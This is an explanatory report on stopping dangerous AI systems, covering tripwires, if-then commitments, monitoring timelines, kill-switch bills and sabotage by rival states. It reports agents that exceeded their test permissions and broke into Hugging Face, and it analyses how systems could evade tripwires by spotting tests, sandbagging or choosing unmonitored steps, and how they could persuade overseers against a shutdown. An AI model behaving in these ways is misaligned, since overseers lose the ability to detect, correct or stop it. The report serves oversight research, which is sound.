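Chip licences could in principle stop models whose weights have been published, because every copy needs a chip to run on. Petrie suggests that later versions of the licences might permit only particular weights or approved tasks. Without this ability, an issuer could stop a dangerous open model only by disabling the whole chip, including any useful work it was doing. Licences could also miss smaller models that run on ordinary computers, since CNAS wanted them mainly for data centre chips, with at most limited controls on consumer hardware.

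Open models also limit what overseers gain by withdrawing a hosted model. They are only months behind the best closed models, so similar abilities may soon be free for anyone to download. The delay could still help if people used it to repair vulnerable software or prepare hospitals for an attack. It would last longer if the developers of open models also withheld similar models.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

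A developer can avoid having to withdraw a model by never releasing it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest ones could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

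Internal use has advantages for an overseer. All the authorised copies run on machines the company knows about. Shutting the model down would interrupt the company's own work, but no customer, such as a hospital or a bank, would lose a service it depends on.

Yet an internal model may have better opportunities to escape than a public one. Companies use their models to write code and do research, which can give the models access to the company's software, its chips and perhaps the systems that monitor them. Outsiders would also have less chance to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment, so a model can cause trouble outside its company without being on sale. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow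 its releases.

If the employees are right about these models, MIRI's plan to halt before anyone trains a dangerous one may already be too late. The companies could still delete the weights while they believe they hold every copy. That would be the most complete shutdown available to them, but it would destroy their most valuable product and leave intact the research and computing power needed to make another.

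## Tripwires and the time they leave for shutdown

A company that wants to delete a model must recognise when to do so while the company still holds every copy. It can choose a condition in advance and agree to pause or shut down the system once someone detects that condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such conditions tripwires in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes the method as testing the system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses a boundary.

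In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains that Bostrom's tripwires monitor a system's abilities, behaviour or internal processing. Overseers might stop a system if it nears a certain skill level in a regular test, if it tries to send a radio signal out of its isolated computer, or if its representation of its own goals changes. They could also set out bait, such as a password the system should not use, and see whether the system uses it.

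Overseers can also monitor how many resources a system uses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the number of helper agents running at once, the rate of their requests to other software and the computing power they consume. Overseers can apply these limits without judging the system's capabilities or goals, but a harmless job that grows unexpectedly will also trip them.

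A capability test can give months of warning, because it may trigger before the system has done anything wrong. A detector of forbidden behaviour gives much less warning, since the behaviour has already begun when it triggers.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have turned capability tripwires into written policies. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the standard form. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay its work if they aren't ready. For example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to ensure that users couldn't get this help and that terrorists couldn't steal the weights. If it couldn't do both, it should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, hoped it would appeal to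 people who disagree about how soon such models will arrive, since those who expect them late would expect the commitments to require little more than testing.

If-then commitments call for a milder response than Bostrom's tripwires. Crossing one of his tripwires ends the project, whereas an if-then commitment requires the developer to add safeguards and to pause only if those safeguards are late.

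*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities for such commitments. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the other two are mass persuasion and automating AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Each description also had to be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. A model that did well on it might still be harmless, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should probably assume the model is dangerous.

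A tripwire must be set below the dangerous level because a model can improve between tests. Suppose a company tests every three months, and the length of the tasks its models can do alone doubles every seven months, the rate recorded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Task length can then grow by about 35 per cent between tests, so the tripwire must be at least 26 per cent below the dangerous level. If the doubling time were half as long, it would have to be at least 45 per cent below. Sudden jumps in capability would require a larger margin.

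OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model with High capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

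OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and prepared to release Astra with stronger safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI was responding to the break-in at Hugging Face as well as to the tripwire.

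The company was also still working out what should follow from a Critical rating. The 2023 version of its framework barred further development of any model still rated Critical after safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework again, now that models were approaching or reaching its thresholds.

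*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025. An updated version adds that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safety measures were inadequate in a February 2026 revision of its policy. Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a company gains little safety by stopping alone while its competitors continue. The promise had the same weakness as Schelling's non-credible threats, because the company could withdraw it once keeping it hurt the company.

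*Retroactive if-then commitments* proposes that companies act on the promises they would have made a few years ago. It argues that people in 2020 might have agreed to pause if an AI appeared to deceive its developers or feign good behaviour, and models have since done this or come close. One could reply that researchers now understand these warning signs better and no longer think each one justifies a pause. But a company under commercial pressure could say the same about any tripwire it had just crossed, so the reply is more convincing from someone who doesn't profit from continuing.

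### How much time there is

A tripwire helps only if overseers can still stop the system after detecting the condition. They need

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the shutdown < time the system needs to get out of reach

"Out of reach" can mean that a copy is running elsewhere or that the damage is beyond repair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people must also identify which components to stop.

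OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the company can stop the output of models used in research within 35 seconds of an instruction. The whole process could therefore take just over an hour, nearly all of it spent detecting the activity and deciding whether to stop it.

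An hour is too long for the model in the earlier example, which could be copied out of the building in about 13 minutes. Over a connection a tenth as fast, copying would take about two and a quarter hours, leaving OpenAI's staff more than an hour to spare. They would still be too late if the monitors missed the first 75 minutes of copying.

Slowing the system can therefore be as useful as speeding up the overseers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes this a design rule under which safeguards should throttle a system that acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, or hold back its outputs, until the overseers catch up. This would make some services slower and more expensive, so developers have an incentive to apply the rule only to the riskiest work.

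Conventional computer security usually works on a longer timescale. *AIR* (2026) notes that the time intruders go unnoticed, and the time defenders take to identify and contain them, are often measured in days or months. Automatic responses can be much faster, but adding deliberation slows them down. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) tested an AI agent that protects users of shared radio spectrum from interference. In ten trials, the agent took a median of about 74 seconds to detect a problem, choose a remedy, apply it and check the result. The design allows 0.2 seconds for a separate automatic reflex that doesn't wait for the agent. Overseers could likewise use an immediate automatic pause to give people time to choose a lasting remedy.

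### How many alarms would be real

An automatic pause would often interrupt harmless work, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose an incident occurs on one day in 1,000, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of incidents but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. Over 1,000 days it would raise an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

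| Change to the example | Real alarms per 1,000 days | False alarms per 1,000 days | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |
| The monitor detects every incident | 1.00 | 9.99 | 9% |
| False alarms are a tenth as common | 0.95 | 1.00 | 49% |
| Incidents are ten times as common | 9.50 | 9.90 | 49% |
| Two independent monitors must agree | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |

Detecting the last few incidents that a monitor would otherwise miss hardly changes how far people can trust its alarms. Requiring two monitors to agree increases that trust far more and misses only about another 5 per cent of incidents. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same unusual but harmless activity might well trigger both monitors.

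Whether to shut down on an alarm also depends on the losses at stake. In the earlier examples, defeat meant a loss of 100, a shutdown meant a loss of 10, and shutdown worked nine times in ten. If ignoring a real alarm always leads to defeat, the average loss per alarm is 8.7 for ignoring every alarm and 10.9 for shutting down each time. A third policy is to pause, at a loss of 1, investigate, and shut down fully only if the danger is real. Its average loss is about 2.7 if the pause works as often as a full shutdown and the investigators reach the right answer.

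So reversible pauses that do little harm can be worth triggering automatically even if nine in ten alarms are false. An automatic full shutdown is better than ignoring the alarm only if defeat is at least 13 times as bad as a shutdown. Someone who thinks defeat could mean human extinction would put the ratio far above 13 and accept many false alarms, but the people who have to work with the system may not accept them. According to Danaher, Bostrom expected that impatient developers might undermine tripwires that repeatedly held up their progress.

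The number of interruptions also grows with the number of systems. One system with this monitor would stop because of a false alarm about once every 100 days. A company with 1,000 such systems, each with its own monitor, would have about ten false alarms a day, and staff would have to deal with each one quickly enough to meet the time condition.

### Markets and reactors

Stock exchanges and nuclear power stations, the models for Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers, have long used automatic stops. American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, although neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. The 7 per cent rule halted the market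 four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

Even a short pause can help. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, but not far enough to trigger a market-wide trading halt under the rules then in force. An automatic rule on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price stopped falling and soon began to recover.

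China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. A threshold that everybody knows can bring forward the behaviour it is meant to stop, and many observers thought this rule had made the falls worse because investors who saw a halt coming hurried to sell first.

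Reactors respond within seconds. In a common design, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction, so a power failure also shuts the reactor down. Many plants measure each important quantity with four separate sensors and shut down if any two show a dangerous value, so one broken sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent a needed one.

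These systems have still failed. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, sensors sent a shutdown signal, but the switches that should have cut the current stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Nobody had noticed the fault three days earlier because an operator pressed the manual control at almost the same moment as a similar signal. At Chernobyl in 1986, inserting the control rods probably made the accident worse, because their graphite tips briefly strengthened the reaction. At Fukushima in 2011, the shutdown worked when the earthquake struck, but the fuel kept producing heat. A tsunami then disabled the cooling, and three cores melted.

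The trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen without a prepared response. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software that its engineers had failed to install on one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server began sending orders by mistake. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code there too.

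Automatic shutdown works best for reactors, where engineers know which measurements mean danger, have tested the response many times, and don't have to guard against deliberate deception by the process they are measuring. Overseers of AI are less sure what to measure, and they must allow for a system that may react to the measurement, as the investors in China did.

### OpenAI's warnings in 2026

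During tests of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had several warnings before this happened. The dates below come from its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 27 June alert. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) describes that alert, citing OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
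| 12 May | Earliest sign that investigators later found |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents doing things their tests did not allow |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who decide that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage of an internal service |
| 11 July | The models get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
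| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June correctly detected a problem two weeks before the outside break-in, but the decision made in response was wrong. The outage of 4 July was a sign of abnormal resource use. OpenAI treated it as a security incident and rebuilt the service, but the leaders did not know what the other team had seen in May, and the tests resumed. Knight Capital also received its warnings in time.

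After the incident, OpenAI introduced a 30-minute rule that makes pausing the default when staff are in doubt. In June, the test had continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. The rule wouldn't help if staff wrongly concluded that an alarm was false, but they would have to do so actively and quickly. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

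OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, leaving ample time for a decision within 30 minutes. These monitors read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and they were not running on the tests involved. But OpenAI also says it used what it learned from investigating the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The estimate is therefore better evidence that they would catch a repeat of the incident than that they would catch a different one.

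The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems, which would remove the 30 minutes for a human decision. It would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm, so it would work best with a pause the company could easily reverse.

### Systems that avoid the tripwire

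A capable system might avoid whatever triggers the alarm. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) acknowledge that a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave exactly like a safe system until its release. The OpenAI agents left many signs over two months, but a more careful system might leave fewer and might conceal its aims until it was strong enough to win.

An alarm can restrict a system even if the system never sets it off. Suppose an alarm sounds when a system sends out more than 10 gigabytes a day. A system that stays within the limit needs 100 days to send out a terabyte of weights, and its developer may replace the model before then. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so some criminals split their money into smaller deposits. The rule still slows them down, and the pattern can give them away.

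This reply is strongest for limits on resources, because a system has to obey them all the time to stay undetected. It is much weaker for capability tests, because a model that deliberately does badly keeps the hidden ability and can use it later. Tripwires on behaviour fall in between. They restrain a system that can't tell when it is being watched, but one that can reliably recognise tests needs to behave well only during them.

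Tripwires also become harder to avoid as a plan gets longer. If each forbidden step has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, independently of the others, a plan with 14 such steps is more likely than not to set off an alarm. With 60 steps the chance is about 95 per cent. Gruetzemacher expects this uncertainty to deter a system that is considering whether to seize control. However, a system that learned which steps nobody monitored could choose those, and the chances would no longer be independent.

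Goldstein and Robinson propose a tripwire that the system would have a reason to trigger. They would give an AI the goal of being shut down and lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open on its own only by hacking. While it couldn't hack, it would work for people in return for access to the safe. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off. The design removes the reason to avoid the tripwire, but only if training produces the intended goal. They accept that the tripwire would not expose a system that had a different goal and was pretending to be safe.

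Limits on resources can work whatever the system's goals are, but only if people leave them in place. Companies want agents that can work for longer, use more computers and start more helpers. A limit that would have restrained a dangerous agent this year may hold up ordinary work next year, and the company may then raise it without any persuasion from the system.

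## Who would order a shutdown, and what it would cost

The staff of the company that runs an AI system are usually best placed to stop it. They hold the weights, control the passwords and tend to hear of trouble first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described companies building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said that no American law guarantees that the companies could do this, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

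### Why a developer might wait

A company that stops its own product bears most of the loss from stopping, but would suffer only part of the harm from letting a dangerous system run. In the earlier example, with losses of 10 from a shutdown and 100 from defeat, stopping was worthwhile once the chance of defeat passed 20 per cent. Suppose the company would suffer only a fifth of the harm, because most of it would fall on strangers and a company can't lose more than it is worth. Its own loss from defeat is then 20, and stopping is worthwhile for it only if the chance of defeat is above 60 per cent. Between 20 and 60 per cent, the company is better off running a system that everyone else would want stopped. This range disappears if executives believe that the disaster would kill them too.

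Customers can also make a company reverse a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI gave way even though it already considered GPT-4o out of date. Nobody thought the model was about to escape, however, and OpenAI might have held firm if anyone had.

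A company may also delay in good faith. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that people may know exactly how powerful a system is and still not want to turn it off until it is too late.

### What American officials can order today

When someone misuses an AI system or the system breaks down, officials can order its owner to act. Colgan and colleagues distinguish these cases from a loss of control, in which the owner may be unable to obey. They expect that if private firms won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts, because officials have no quick and lawful way to cut the power.

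Congress wrote the main emergency powers over electricity to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver power in an emergency. Another section of the act covers attacks on the grid, but the president must first declare an emergency in writing, and the measures must protect or restore the grid's reliability. The government might be able to use that section to cut power to an AI agent that was attacking power stations, but probably not to one that was emptying bank accounts. Utilities have a legal duty to serve their customers, and state rules generally require them to give notice before disconnecting anyone. A utility that cut off a data centre at the federal government's informal request could expect lawsuits from the companies with servers inside.

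A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side, but someone with a legal claim has to ask for it, name the right party and show that serious harm is imminent. The government has used courts to remove dangerous software before. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners. This was more than a month after Microsoft disclosed that the hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email program, and an AI agent might copy itself in minutes.

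Export control has worked faster. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, but the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's objection, made in a Lawfare piece about the order, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard.

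### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a framework on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Their House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down.

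The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding a capability or action from a monitor, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement.

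A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. If five days passed without an answer, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the order would be a pause that officials could lift, but someone could still steal them.

Defying an order could lead to a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than the larger fine. The fines also require notice and a hearing first, but the attorney general could ask a court for faster relief. Few large companies would openly defy both a minister and a judge.

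The bill's definitions leave out several of the systems that overseers might most want to stop.

| System | Could the secretary order a shutdown under the bill? |
|---|---|
| A hosted model from a large developer | Yes, after a covered incident |
| The adapted agent in the example from Colgan and colleagues | Probably not, since the mid-sized firm earns too little from it and the developer has no control over it |
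| A model that a company uses only internally | Probably not, since nobody outside has access to it |
| Downloaded copies of an open-weight model | Generally not, since most people running them fall below the revenue limit |

The July break-in might not have qualified either. Covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this one began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the models reached the internet. The department could also widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, since the bill requires it to update them every year.

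Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A report could help the government learn from the incident but would come far too late to help stop a fast-moving one, so the government would depend on the company's own response. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals generally focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

Supporters mainly want to settle that question of authority before an emergency. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard", and Moran said that people should keep the ability to control the technology they build. Critics worry about who would use the power. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, called it a catch that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’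 won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argued that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. A switch that reaches every customer of a large AI company would attract hackers and hostile governments.

The record of internet shutdowns gives good reason to fear abuse. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Many coincided with protests or armed conflict, and some governments cut connections to stop pupils cheating in exams. The bill would give an official wide discretion, because its definition of a loss of control covers a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which could include many software bugs. A company's main protections, the appeals court and a compulsory report to Congress, would come only after the shutdown.

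At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, was preparing his own bill in September, but senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

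In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The narrower law he signed in 2025 requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it doesn't require an off switch. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, whereas Lieu wants federal rules that states can exceed.

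### The British refusal

In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill targets data centres instead of companies. The Labour MP proposed that regulations could give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the amendment with him, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties backed it. The amendment sets no revenue limit, so it could cover a small firm's agent running on rented machines, which the American bill probably couldn't.

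ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. The article also reported the objection that British firms rely heavily on foreign technology, which a British minister can't switch off.

The UK government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The government's reason, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Kokotajlo agreed that a kill switch would do little to protect Britain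 from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

This is a good argument about models that run abroad, but a poor one about an agent in a data centre in Slough. A minister with the power could stop that agent whatever happened in Virginia. The power may rarely help, but apart from the risk of misuse, the government would lose little by preparing for the cases in which it does.

Ministers have since moved partly towards the campaigners' position. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore strengthening the same bill against AI risks, including loss of control. It also said the government was working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going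 wrong and step in. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists new duties for data centres and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but no power to order a shutdown.

### Sabotage by a rival state

A foreign government may be able to stop an AI project without anyone's permission. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after being attacked.

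If a state is close to building an AI far more capable than people, its rivals have a reason to stop the project whether or not the state can control the system. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, the system endangers everyone. Sabotage may also be much cheaper than catching up. The rivals could corrupt the training, attack the site's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. A leading state that expects this should hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the great powers were already in this position. To make the situation more stable, they proposed clarifying the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

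The threat depends on seeing the project in time. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show what it is computing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warned that chips and electricity are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can achieve more with the same equipment. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to earlier critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja put more trust in espionage. Spies may well steal a company's plans and messages. But OpenAI itself took two months to understand what its agents were doing before the July break-in, and a foreign intelligence service would often know less.

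Rivals also need to agree on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most concerned about AI systems that do AI research by themselves, with each generation building a better one. The forecaster Peter Wildeford objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that this kind of progress has no clear line to cross. David Abecassis of MIRI wanted an earlier threshold, since an attack at the final stage may come too late. One reply to Wildeford is that nuclear powers have also lived with vague red lines, and a leader who doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. But a leader may also take a series of small steps, thinking none of them large enough to start a war. In November 2026, Burnham warned that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. He was describing a gradual approach to a threshold whose location no one had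 announced.

A nuclear power can credibly threaten to retaliate because it would do so after being attacked, when it has little left to lose. Under MAIM, the weaker state has to strike first, in peacetime, at a country that may have nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND emphasized this difference in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but often only causes delay. Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more.

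The leader can also spread its training over many sites or build them underground. Supporters of MAIM can reply that this construction takes years and that rivals would see it and might attack sooner. That may be true of the largest sites, but a threat of sabotage still gives projects a reason to hide, and a project that hides from foreign governments is harder for its own government to find and stop.

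MAIM has one advantage over the domestic arrangements. An AI system that had won over its developer and its government would still have to deal with a foreign power with its own reasons to attack. This protects people only while the system is still in places the foreign power can find.

### What people lose in a shutdown

Accidental outages give some idea of the harm from a deliberate shutdown.

| Outage | Cause and duration | Effects |
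|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 4 October 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected its data centres for about six hours | Billions of people lost its services, and engineers lost the internal tools they needed for the repair |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A faulty security update was online for 78 minutes | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks were disrupted |
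| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | An automation error removed the network address of a database service, and recovery took about 15 hours | Banks, games, messaging apps and home cameras failed in many countries |

CrowdStrike's staff withdrew their update in just over an hour, but the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The losses from a shutdown therefore continue until everything that depended on the system is running again, which may take much longer than the shutdown itself.

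Withdrawing one AI model should do less harm than these outages if customers can switch to another, as Anthropic's customers could in June 2026. They would have fewer substitutes in an emergency that affected every model from one company, or every chip with the same lock. As the Facebook outage suggests, overseers who use AI for security or communications might also switch off systems they need to manage the emergency.

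The harm from a shutdown will grow as people hand over more work to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control this way even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind. By the time people dislike the result, they may no longer have the influence to change it or a tolerable way to do without AI.

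The table uses the earlier formula to show how this affects an exit. The loss from defeat is still 100, and a shutdown is assumed to work nine times in ten.

| Loss from a shutdown | Chance of defeat above which a shutdown is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 60 | 70% |
| 90 or more | Never |

A threat to shut the system down loses credibility at the same rate. When the loss is 60, a system or its owner can expect overseers to tolerate any conduct that keeps the chance of defeat below 70 per cent. Even officials who put the loss from defeat far above 100 because they fear extinction may hesitate, since the patients and employees a shutdown would hurt can complain now.

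People may also lose the skills they would need after a shutdown. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, switching the AI off would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never used it.

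Hospitals and utilities can limit the harm by keeping a fallback. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for the government to consider requiring companies to be able to switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This is cheap if companies plan for it and practise it, but they have little reason to pay for a backup they hope never to use. An earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the fault that led to the shutdown.

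### Persuading whoever holds the switch

A capable system might not need to disable its switch if it could persuade its overseers not to use it. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates that had a clear winner. These were short debates between strangers, and an official who has been warned about manipulation would be harder to persuade. But today's models are much more capable, and one that works beside an official every day would have far more information about that person.

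The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tested a more extreme case in 2002 by playing an AI locked in a computer. He talked by text with two people who had been sure they would never release the AI, and both released it. He never published the conversations, and he lost two of three later attempts. The participants knew that no real AI would escape, so the results are weak evidence about a real emergency.

A system that runs a hospital's records could try to persuade its overseers not to shut it down by truthfully describing what would happen to patients if it stopped. The more people depend on the system, the stronger this argument becomes, even if the system is dangerous. Overseers can protect themselves by keeping the person who decides on a shutdown away from the system and getting advice from elsewhere. But a government that uses the same model to write its briefings would have trouble finding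 advice that the model hadn't influenced.

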